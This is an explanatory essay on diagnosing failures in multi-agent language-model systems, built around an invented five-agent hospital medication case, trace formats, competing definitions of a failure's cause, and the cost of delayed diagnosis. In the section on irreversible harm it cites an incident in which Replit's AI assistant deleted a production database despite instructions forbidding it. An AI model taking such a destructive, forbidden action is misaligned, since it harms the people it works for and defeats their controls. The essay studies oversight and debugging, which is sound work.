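# Diagnosing failures in deployed multi-agent language-model systems in high-stakes domains

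## Multi-agent systems, their traces and their failures

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn one into an *agent* by giving it a role, instructions and tools, and letting it act in steps. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that divide a task and pass messages or files to one another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines these agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

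Multi-agent systems are appealing because they can take on more work than a single agent. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as an ordinary chat. Both figures are the company's own and apply to its models of mid-2025. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, while only 21% reported a mature governance model for them.

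When a multi-agent system makes a mistake, the mistake often appears far from where it began. For example, one agent might misread a document and three others build on the misreading, while the person who notices the error sees only the final output. Diagnosis means tracing the error from that output back to its source, mainly using the system's record of its run.

### The parts of a system and the record of a run

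A *tool* is an ordinary program that an agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or a hospital's ordering system. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the agent's *context*, the text that the model receives next. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in its context. If the software leaves something out, the agent can't use it unless it happens to look it up.

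The *orchestrator* plans the work and decides which agent acts next. It can be an agent or a plain program. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a strategy and starts several subagents that search in parallel. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

A *handoff* is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and handoffs go wrong easily. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, three subagents each interpreted their instruction plausibly, but one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while the other two duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

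A *step* is one action by one agent: a message, a decision or a tool call. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) models a run as a series of turns in which exactly one agent acts at a time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same scheme and writes step $t$ as an input $x_t$ to the active agent and an output $y_t$ from it. This is a simplification, since some agents, such as Anthropic's subagents, work in parallel. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) excludes asynchronous runs. The results of all three papers therefore concern systems whose agents take turns.

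The ordered record of a run's steps is its *trace*. A *full trace* keeps both $x_t$ and $y_t$ for every step, while an *output-only trace* keeps only $y_t$. Traces can be long. *ReCast* (2026) uses 175 failed multi-agent runs from Chen and colleagues' collection for its evaluation. These runs average 25.1 steps, and the longest has 59. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), the raw record of a long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

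According to Wang and colleagues, a trace records identifiers, operation types and the links between operations in a fixed structure, but the messages are free text. They also find that logging tools capture what individual agents do far more consistently than what passes between them. This is a problem because a handoff is where one agent's mistake passes to the next.

### An invented hospital case

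The following case is invented. A hospital uses five agents to process medication orders.

1. A triage agent classifies a newly admitted patient.
2. A specialist agent receives a context, assembled by the system, that includes a poor kidney-function result. It writes a summary of the patient and leaves the result out.
3. A pharmacist agent reads the summary and proposes the standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood.
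4. A reviewer agent, whose job is to check doses against kidney function, approves the dose.
5. A coordinator agent files the order.

Two days later a nurse notices that the dose is too high for this patient.

The agents resemble those in the healthcare scenarios that Wang (2026) generated in *AGENTTRACE* to test a method for diagnosing failures. In those scenarios, which are also synthetic, a triager, a specialist, a pharmacist and a coordinator consult in a chain.

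In a full trace, the record of step 2 might look like this. The layout follows the one that Chen and colleagues use.

```json
{
  "step_id": 2,
  "agent_id": 1,
  "agent_name": "SpecialistAgent",
  "input_context": "Summarise this patient for the pharmacist. Triage: urgent, respiratory. Age 78. Chest infection. Temperature 38.6. eGFR 24. No known allergies.",
  "output_content": "78-year-old with a chest infection and fever. No known allergies. Suitable for standard treatment."
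}
```

The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. A healthy young adult usually scores around 90 or more, so 24 is poor. Anyone who compares the input with the output can see that the number is missing from the output.

An output-only trace would omit the input line and leave only a reasonable-looking summary of an elderly patient with a chest infection. A reader could no longer tell whether the specialist agent dropped the kidney result or never received it. The first fault would need a repair to the agent's instructions, and the second a repair to the software that assembles its context.

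### Why ordinary debugging falls short

According to Chen and colleagues, established techniques for locating software faults assume that a program has discrete states, traceable execution and components that behave more or less deterministically. Multi-agent systems fit none of these assumptions well.

State is the information that a system carries from one step to the next. In a conventional hospital program, the kidney result would be stored in a named field, and a developer could set an alarm for when that field went blank. In the invented case, the result appears in a sentence of a free-text summary and then disappears. This would not trigger such an alarm, because a free-text summary has no field for kidney function.

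An agent can also reverse the meaning of its source without visibly damaging the data. In one of Wang's constructed scenarios, an agent that reviews research papers reports that the field is replacing attention, a core component of today's language models, when the papers describe improvements to it. Two steps later, another agent writes that transformers, the models built around attention, are becoming obsolete. Every sentence is grammatical, so a search for malformed data would find nothing, and a person has to read and understand the messages to catch the error. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a diagnosis tool motivated by the same difficulty, which arises because developers usually scan the logs, and in these systems the logs consist largely of conversation.

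Outputs also vary between runs. If the hospital system is run again on the same patient, the specialist agent may well mention the kidneys. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, and Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that developers may not be able to reproduce a failure consistently, and that some failures appear only in specific circumstances. Huo and colleagues point out that even when developers observe a failure, they may be unable to tell whether it came from a defect, random variation, a problem in the environment or some mixture of these.

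These failures also lack the error message that a conventional program usually leaves when it crashes, which points to where it stopped. Ma and colleagues exclude crashes and use "failure" only for runs that finish without interruption and produce a wrong or unsatisfactory result. The hospital case is a failure of this sort. All five agents did something, the order went through, and no alarm sounded.

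Standard logging formats do little to help with this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording the activity of AI agents, requires an error field only if an operation ended in an error, with examples such as a timeout or an invalid server certificate. The reviewer agent's mistaken approval in step 4 produced no such error, so it would be logged as a completed operation and look much like the agent's correct approvals.

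Automatic checks on the content also face what software testers call the oracle problem. To flag a wrong output, a test needs some account of the right one. Huo and colleagues note that the same request to an agent can have several different and equally acceptable answers. A pharmacist could check the dose in step 3 against a reference table, but no such table exists for patient summaries.

Ordinary programs can also return wrong answers without crashing, and programs with many parallel parts are known for faults that disappear when someone tries to reproduce them. But the developer of an ordinary program can usually find the faulty rule in the code and read it, whereas no line of code in the hospital system makes it leave out kidney results.

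### Four tasks inside "debugging"

People use "debugging" to mean at least four different tasks, and it matters which one a given method performs. Huo and colleagues, for example, treat noticing a failure and locating its source as a single stage.

*Detection* means establishing that a run failed. On a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), this takes almost no effort because each problem comes with its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both test diagnosis methods with and without the correct answer, and testing without it is much closer to how a hospital would use them. Detection in a deployed system may depend on users, for example through the thumbs-down button that Ma and colleagues mention. In the invented case, a nurse detected the failure after two days.

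*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate stage between evaluating the system and refining it. Knowing that a run failed may not tell a team much about why. Anthropic's users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", but the engineers couldn't see whether bad search queries, poor choices of source or broken tools were to blame until they added full tracing to the live system. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* observes that different faults can look alike from outside, so the symptom doesn't reliably identify the fault. In the hospital case, even a full trace leaves two serious candidates, the specialist agent that left out the result in step 2 and the reviewer agent in step 4 that existed to catch this kind of error.

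*Repair* means changing the system so that the fault doesn't recur. The change doesn't have to be to the agent that was found at fault. The hospital's developers could rewrite the specialist agent's instructions, send laboratory results directly to the pharmacist agent, or replace the reviewer agent with a conventional program that looks up the eGFR and blocks the order. Replacing the reviewer agent might be the best repair even if everyone agreed that step 2 was at fault.

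*Checking the repair* means running the changed system to see whether the failure is gone. Ma and colleagues argue that an attribution read off a log is only an "untested hypothesis" until someone does a check of this kind. Their method edits the suspect message or plan and reruns the system from that point.

Random variation complicates this last job. Suppose that the specialist agent omits the kidney result in one run out of five, that the order is wrong only in those runs, and that runs are independent of one another. The unrepaired system would then pass a single rerun 80% of the time and ten reruns in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10). A developer who makes a useless change, reruns the case once and sees a correct order could easily conclude that the change worked.

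### Before and after the failure

*Post-hoc analysis* means using the trace of a failed run to find out what went wrong. It can begin only once somebody has noticed the failure, and it can't undo any harm the run has done.

*Prevention* covers the measures a team takes before or during a run to stop a failure, such as tests, permission limits and approvals. The reviewer agent in the hospital was one such measure, but it let the error through.

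In their checklist for organisations, Huo and colleagues list trace capture among the steps to take before deployment, because nobody can debug later failures without it. A hospital that starts logging on the day the nurse reports a problem has no trace of the run she is reporting.

A use of a multi-agent system is *high-stakes* if its errors cause serious harm or loss, are hard to reverse, or affect third parties. The hospital case meets all three conditions. Nobody can take back two days of doses, and the patient neither built the system nor chose to use it. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands loan approvals to an agent. The bank can reverse a wrongful refusal, but the applicant goes without the loan until somebody finds the mistake. Wang argues that identifying failures quickly is critical to trust and safety in such domains, because the harm can continue for as long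 as the error goes unexplained.

Most of the failed runs available to researchers come from lower-stakes tasks. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from general question-answering and web tasks, and Chen and colleagues added programming. Chen and colleagues explain their trace format using a plan for a three-day trip to Walt Disney World, in which a bad handoff might waste an afternoon.

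## Why time to diagnosis matters, and what prevention leaves undone

Long runs fail often, even when each step is very likely to go right. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, and a single failed step ruins the result. The run succeeds with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. At 0.98 per step, the success rate drops to 36%, and at 0.999 it rises to 95%.

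*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the same arithmetic around. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps $H$ that it can complete with an overall success rate $s$ follows from $p^H = s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The success rate falls to one half after 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and after 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. If a developer gives the better model tasks ten times as long, the failure rate is the same as before, and there is ten times as much trace to read.

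In the model, the first bad step in a failed 50-step run comes on average at about step 23, so a diagnosis that starts from the end of the run has to reach back roughly 27 steps.

It's unclear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a run. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that it does, like the risk that a radioactive atom decays. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the usual data can't show how the risk changes during a task, because they compare different tasks, some of which are harder than others.

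For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% risk of error per step, and half are hard, with a 1.9% risk. The average risk at the first step is 1%. After 50 steps, 95% of the easy runs but only 38% of the hard ones are still error-free, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 0.6%. The risk appears to have fallen, although it hasn't changed in any single run. This matters for diagnosis because errors that cluster in one kind of task are easier to track down than errors that could occur in any task.

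### Errors that agents catch and errors they spread

The steps of a multi-agent run aren't independent either. A reviewer can catch an earlier mistake, which makes the run safer than the simple calculation suggests. But a mistake in a shared message reaches every agent that reads it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) traces both effects to one design choice in its model, which is to give each agent the original prompt and everything earlier agents wrote. Each agent can therefore improve on the earlier work, but it can also inherit the errors.

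*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked this spread by planting a recognisable error in the first agent's instructions and measuring the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In frameworks that arrange agents in a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error when it receives it from several other agents at once.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without an injected error and compared what each agent received and produced. An agent may reject the error, revise it or adopt it, and different mixtures of these responses can lead to the same final answer. They estimated each agent's response separately, then chained the estimates to predict how strongly a whole workflow would react to an error. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the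 measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method selected raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. The study used injected errors in question answering, so it doesn't measure how often a deployed system would fail.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent architectures, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. In *independent* systems, agents work in isolation and a program joins their outputs without checking them. *Centralised* systems pass the work through an orchestrator that checks it, *decentralised* systems have agents debate one another, and *hybrid* systems do some of both. The paper's best-known result is that independent systems amplified errors by a factor of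 17.2, decentralised systems by 7.8, hybrid systems by 5.1 and centralised systems by 4.4.

The amplification figures use token counts in the traces to estimate how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. The paper puts the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, and its average success rates imply lower ratios, from 0.98 for decentralised systems to 1.18 for independent ones. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret because the paper records no coordination failures in independent systems, whose agents never communicate. Amplification had no significant effect on performance in a regression that included other measures of coordination.

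The paper's counts of particular errors are more useful here. Architectures in which agents check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent systems made 4.6% more. The centralised systems improved most on what Kim and colleagues call context omission, failing to use information established earlier. They reduced the rate to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. The specialist agent in the hospital case made this kind of mistake.

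Checking therefore helps a good deal but leaves many failures. If it cut the per-step error rate in the 50-step example by the same 22.7%, the success rate would rise from 60% to about 68%, so about a third of the runs would still fail.

### What a day of delay costs

A faulty system keeps producing wrong results until somebody repairs it. If it handles $n$ cases a day and the fault corrupts a share $c$ of them, the number of affected cases is

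$$A = n \times c \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{repair}})$$

where the times are in days and the clock starts when the fault first appears. Take a system that handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the team needs five days to notice, four to diagnose and one to repair, the fault affects 200 cases. Cutting the diagnosis to one hour brings this down to about 121.

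Each day of delay adds 20 cases, whichever stage it occurs in. If nobody notices the fault for 30 days, diagnosing it in one hour still spares 79 people, but now out of 700. A team in that position should probably work on detection first.

The time to detection also depends on how common the fault is. If people notice and report one wrong result in a hundred, then on average 100 wrong results accumulate before the first report. The following figures again assume 2,000 cases a day and a one-day repair.

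| Share of cases corrupted | Average time to first report | Affected cases, four-day diagnosis | Affected cases, one-hour diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 hours | 1,100 | 308 |
| 1% | 5 days | 200 | 121 |
| 0.1% | 50 days | 110 | 102 |

Fast diagnosis prevents most of the harm from the common fault but hardly any from the rare one, because nearly all of the rare fault's harm happens before anyone knows there's a problem.

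The formula assumes that the system keeps running. If the team switches it off at the first report, the 1% fault affects only about 100 cases, but the time spent on diagnosis becomes downtime. Over the five days of diagnosis and repair, 10,000 cases must be handled another way. This is much easier for a hospital that still has staff to process orders by hand than for one that has let them go.

The formula also assumes that the first diagnosis is correct. This is optimistic, because Huo and colleagues report that even the best models locate the failure point with only modest accuracy. Suppose the one-hour diagnosis is right half the time, and each wrong one leads to a useless one-day repair before the team tries again. The team then needs two attempts on average, and the expected number of affected cases rises from 121 to about 142.

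The running time of a diagnostic program matters much less. Wang reports that AGENTTRACE takes 0.12 seconds per trace, compared with 8.3 seconds for a language model. At 20 wrong cases a day, saving eight seconds on one trace prevents about 0.002 of a wrong case. The difference is noticeable only if a team analyzes every trace from the ten days of the fault. Processing 20,000 traces one at a time would take 40 minutes with the faster method and about 46 hours with the slower one.

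### Prevention and post-hoc analysis compared

Prevention acts before the harm, so somebody has to anticipate the failure. A tester must know what a wrong output looks like, and a developer setting a permission limit must know which action to forbid. Post-hoc analysis starts from a failure that has already happened, so nobody needs to have predicted it, though the team must have decided beforehand what to log.

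Tests easily miss rare failures. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs, and a team would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both figures apply only if the tests cover the situations in which the fault occurs. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with requirements such as security, privacy, resilience or compliance with policy.

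Post-hoc analysis misses a different set of failures, those that nobody reports. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend that domain experts regularly read a sample of traces, including some from runs that seem to have gone well. They also suggest automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failed steps. These alerts would not catch the failure in the hospital patient's case, because that run contained neither.

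Preventive checks also require work on every run, including those that would have succeeded anyway, whereas post-hoc analysis requires logging every run but investigating only the failures. If a pharmacist spent one minute approving each of 2,000 daily orders, that would take 33 hours of work a day. Automated checking takes less work, but the total is still substantial over many runs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised systems took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and the average success rates were almost identical (46.3% and 46.6%). Results varied widely by task, however, and the same architecture improved them by 80.8% on financial analysis and worsened them by 50.3% on a planning game.

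Each diagnosed failure can then improve prevention. Once the hospital's developers know that the specialist agent drops kidney results, they can write a test that gives it patients with poor kidney function and checks whether the summary includes the result. If the agent drops the result one time in five, 14 runs give them a better than 95% chance of catching the failure. They could also add a hard limit that makes the ordering system reject any dose of this drug submitted without an eGFR. Both measures are obvious and easy to implement after the diagnosis, but the developers might not have thought of them before it.

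Huo and colleagues observe that commercial tracing tools show developers how an agent behaved, but developers rarely turn what they see into automated tests. Some researchers want agents to learn from traces of their own failed runs instead. Huo and colleagues warn that the lessons an agent draws may be wrong or contradict one another, and they ask who would audit the resulting changes.

Prevention and diagnosis can overlap. Some systems diagnose an error during a run and restart from the faulty step, which prevents harm if they correct the output before anyone acts on it.

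### When the first harm is irreversible

The most serious objection to relying on post-hoc analysis is that even a perfect diagnosis comes too late for the first victim, such as a patient killed by an overdose. On this view, money spent on diagnosis would be better spent on preventing the first failure.

An operator should require approval for an action, or block it altogether, where one mistake can kill someone or wipe out a company's records. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. The cost-of-delay formula counts all cases equally, so it understates the importance of those few. Under Huo and colleagues' checklist, organisations settle in advance which decisions a person must review before the agent carries them out, which a person can review afterwards, and which the agent may take alone.

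But the objection depends on prevention working, and in a case that needs diagnosing it has usually failed already. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Those instructions were a preventive measure, and they were too weak. The hospital's reviewer agent failed too, and without a diagnosis the hospital might respond by adding a second reviewer, which would read the same incomplete summary and approve the same dose.

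Most of the harm from a persistent fault also comes after the first case. In the worked example, 199 of the 200 people affected are harmed after the first. If one of the 200 cases is catastrophic, and each is equally likely to be the one, a one-hour diagnosis has about a 40% chance of preventing that case.

Diagnosis also helps find the people the fault has already harmed. The system handled 20,000 cases during the ten days of the fault, and a hospital that doesn't know the cause would have to recheck all of them to find the 200 bad ones. If it knows the cause and has full traces, it can search for runs in which a low eGFR appears in the specialist agent's input but not in its output. Some of those patients may still be taking the wrong dose, so for them the harm isn't yet irreversible.

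### Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

Some agents are much easier to diagnose than others with the same average accuracy on a benchmark. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, so developers can debug those tasks and keep the agent away from them in the meantime, while another may fail on different tasks in each run.

Their measure of *outcome consistency* does. Researchers run each task several times and record the share $p$ of runs that succeed. The task's score is $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks.

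Two agents that are both 60% accurate can score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, given enough runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which is too few to show the full gap because the second agent would score about 0.23 on average.

They define twelve such measures under four headings. Besides consistency, they measure *robustness*, which compares accuracy under disturbances, such as tool failures or reworded instructions, with normal accuracy. *Predictability* concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the violations are:

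$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The overall reliability score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a high average score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Across these releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which complicates an audit. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success more closely. On GAIA, however, their confidence was not noticeably better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones,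 which operators would need to send doubtful cases to a person. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They left multi-agent systems, where one agent's failure can spread to others, for future work.

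### What people can rely on after a failure

An error rate alone gives an operator little to act on. If the hospital knows only that 1% of its orders are wrong, it has to distrust all 2,000 daily orders equally. Suppose a diagnosis traces the errors to a fault that affects only orders for patients with poor kidney function. These orders make up 5% of the total, and one in five of them is wrong. The hospital can send those 100 orders a day to a human pharmacist and keep using the system for the rest.

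The diagnosis also makes it easier to trust the repair. A hospital that didn't know the cause would have to check about 3,000 orders and find no errors before it could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.1%. If it knows the cause, it can concentrate on the kidney patients. Finding no errors in 299 of their orders would put their error rate below 1% with the same confidence, which would mean the fault affects fewer than 0.05% of all orders.

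An operator needs fast diagnosis more when no person checks the system's output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The patients' questions are narrower. They want to know whether the fault affected their own order and whether it could happen to them again. The hospital can't answer either question with much confidence until it knows the cause. Compensation, however, doesn't always require an explanation. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages because it was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote. The customer could win without anyone explaining why the chatbot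 got the policy wrong. An explanation would have mattered more to other customers who had received the same advice and didn't know that it was false.

Regulators of older technologies can demand a numerical guarantee. Aviation authorities, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a guarantee requires an agreed definition of failure, a known range of situations and fixed operating conditions. According to Rabanser and colleagues, AI agents currently have none of these. They propose minimum reliability scores before deployment, together with incident reports and post-mortems as in other safety-critical industries. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying problems. Regulators that can't yet rely on a failure rate have more reason to ask how an operator explained its past failures and what it changed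 as a result.

However, the link between diagnosis and trust has not been demonstrated. Wang also argues for it, but the experiments measure speed and accuracy on constructed scenarios, not trust. A wrong explanation can also do harm, because people act on it. For example, if the specialist agent drops both kidney and liver results but the hospital diagnoses only the kidney problem, the hospital will keep trusting the system with liver patients who still need a human check.

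## Which step counts as the cause of a failure

The hospital run contains two mistakes, the specialist agent's omission in step 2 and the reviewer agent's approval in step 4. Researchers use several definitions of "cause", and which mistake caused the overdose depends on the definition.

### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues proposed a definition that later papers, such as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), have kept. Write $\tau$ for the run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a *decisive error* if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. The indicator $\Delta$ is then 1, and in all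 other cases it is 0:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\times\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

A run can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the cause:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Here $i^*$ is the responsible agent and $t^*$ is the step at which it went wrong.

In the hospital run, correcting either of two errors would have prevented the failure. If the specialist agent had included the eGFR of 24, the pharmacist agent would have proposed a lower dose. If the reviewer agent had refused to approve a dose without a kidney result, the pharmacist agent would have had to look up the result and try again. Both errors are decisive, but the specialist agent's error came first, at step 2, so the specialist agent is the cause.

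The preference for the earliest error is a convention, since the test itself doesn't make step 2 more of a cause than step 4. Even Zhang and colleagues' annotators had a different instruction, which was to choose the agent with "the most serious mistake" if several had erred. An annotator who thinks a failed safety check is worse than an incomplete summary would pick the reviewer agent.

### The point of no return

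Chen and colleagues look for the moment when nothing could save the run any more. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ the set of ways in which the system could continue from there. The symbol $\oplus$ joins a beginning to a continuation, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure (the reverse of $Z$). The cause is the earliest step after which every continuation fails:

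$$t^*=\min\{t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}\oplus\mathcal{T}')=0 \text{ for every } \mathcal{T}'\in\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})\}$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$. The hospital run could still succeed after step 2, since the reviewer agent could ask for the missing result, but it couldn't after step 4, because no later agent had the job of checking the dose. The reviewer agent is therefore the cause under this definition.

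That argument relies on roles, which don't appear in the formula. The coordinator agent in step 5 could in principle have noticed the problem too, and a language model will produce almost any text with some tiny probability. So the formula, read literally, would rarely count a run as lost before its last step. Chen and colleagues bring in roles in words instead. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent is "explicitly responsible for checking and correcting it", and if that agent misses the mistake, they blame that agent for the failure.

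### The earliest correctable node in a graph

Wang represents a run as a graph. Each action is a node, and an arrow leads from one action to another if the same agent took them in succession, if the first sent a message that the second received, or if the first produced data that the second used. Wang defines the root cause as the "earliest decision point whose correction would prevent the error". A diagnostician finds it by following the arrows backwards from where the error surfaced. In this case, they lead from the filed order through the approval and the dose to the specialist agent's summary, and then to the triage. The triage was correct, so the root cause is again step 2, the summary.

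The graph leaves out mistakes that never fed into the bad output, which shortens the search. But a graph, unlike a list, may have no single earliest mistake, because two subagents working in parallel can each contribute one.

In one of Wang's scenarios, a coding agent introduces a bug in step 3, a reviewer agent writes "Code looks correct" in step 4, and the tests crash in step 5. Wang counts step 3 as the cause, but under Chen and colleagues' role-based reading it would be step 4, because the reviewer agent's job was to catch such bugs.

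### What each answer is good for

Naming step 2 as the cause helps whoever maintains the specialist agent's instructions, and naming step 4 helps whoever maintains the safety check. If only step 2 is repaired, the reviewer agent would still pass the next incomplete summary, perhaps one without a liver result. Repairing only step 4 means the specialist agent keeps dropping kidney results and the reviewer agent has to keep sending orders back.

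*DCFA* (2026) argues that the earliest decisive error is the most practical point for repair. Some benchmarks instead label every error in a run, or the error that set off a chain of bad reasoning. *DCFA*'s claim is plausible when the agent that made the first mistake is also the easiest thing to change. In the hospital, it may well be easier to add a program that blocks any order without an eGFR than to change that agent.

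The cause is harder to define when the purpose is to assign accountability. If one company supplied the specialist agent and another supplied the reviewer agent, choosing a definition comes close to choosing which company pays. A research team's convention about the "earliest" step is a poor basis for that decision.

### Causes defined by what the agents would do again

All three definitions depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead tests what happens if the same agent decides again. It reruns a step many times with the same model and instructions, runs all later steps afresh each time, and records how often the outcome changes.

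This can blame a step where nothing went wrong. Suppose the specialist agent drops the kidney result in one out of five runs, and the other agents always act on the summary as written. If the triage agent redoes step 1, the specialist agent must also redo step 2, and this time it will probably keep the result. Redoing step 1 therefore seems to fix the failure, even though the triage agent did nothing wrong. To avoid this, Shah identifies the cause as the *latest* step where redoing the decision still makes a measurable difference.

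| First step that the agents redo | Runs rescued if the reviewer agent never asks for a missing result | Runs rescued if it asks 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, triage | 80% | 86% |
| 2, specialist | 80% | 86% |
| 3, pharmacist | 0% | 30% |
| 4, reviewer | 0% | 30% |
| 5, coordinator | 0% | 0% |
| **Cause under Shah's rule** | **Step 2** | **Step 4** |

So a reviewer agent can be the cause of a failure if it sometimes does its job, but not if it never does. This makes sense for finding where the run's outcome was still undecided, but it is backwards for judging the reviewer. Chen and colleagues' formula has the same problem if "every continuation" means every continuation the actual system would produce. In that case, they can blame a reviewer that never does its job only by appealing to roles.

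*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. A language model proposes $K$ replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The result therefore depends on how many replacements the developer tries. If each has a 10% chance of making the run succeed, the step has a 10% chance of counting as responsible with one replacement and an 88% chance with twenty.

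### Two errors, either of which is enough

Suppose the hospital system has no reviewer agent, and the pharmacist agent also misplaces a decimal point and orders ten times the dose it intended. Correcting only the summary leaves the tenfold error, and correcting only the decimal point leaves a standard dose that is still too high for this patient. Neither correction alone prevents the failure, so the run has no decisive error and therefore no earliest one. If the reviewer agent is put back, its approval becomes the only decisive error, so the pharmacist agent's mistake has shifted the blame from the specialist agent to the reviewer agent.

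This assumes that the pharmacist agent repeats its slip in the corrected run. But Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes the slip and makes step 2 decisive again. It also makes the definition too broad. A harmless typing error by the triage agent in step 1 would count as the cause of the overdose, because correcting it would also correct steps 2 to 5.

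Chen and colleagues' rule works better in this case. Without a reviewer agent, the run is bound to fail after step 2, wherever the pharmacist agent puts the decimal point.

The theory of *actual causation*, which asks what caused a particular event, allows a cause to consist of several actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) starts from the *but-for test* familiar from law. A set of actions is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without them and no smaller part of the set passes the test. For the hospital without a reviewer agent, the cause is the omission and the slip together.

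The but-for test struggles with agents that would have made the same mistake later. Suppose an agent wrongly issues a refund in step 4, and would have issued it in step 6 if it hadn't done so already. A developer who corrects step 4 and reruns the system sees the refund go out anyway, and step 4 looks innocent. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by allowing some of the other actions to stay as they actually were. In the latest version of their definition, a set of actions $A$ is a cause if:

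1. the actions in $A$ and the outcome really occurred;
2. for some set $W$ of other actions, changing $A$ while holding $W$ at what actually happened would have avoided the outcome;
3. no smaller part of $A$ meets the first two conditions.

In the actual run, the agent issued no refund in step 6. If we hold that fixed and correct step 4, the agent never issues the refund, so step 4 is the cause.

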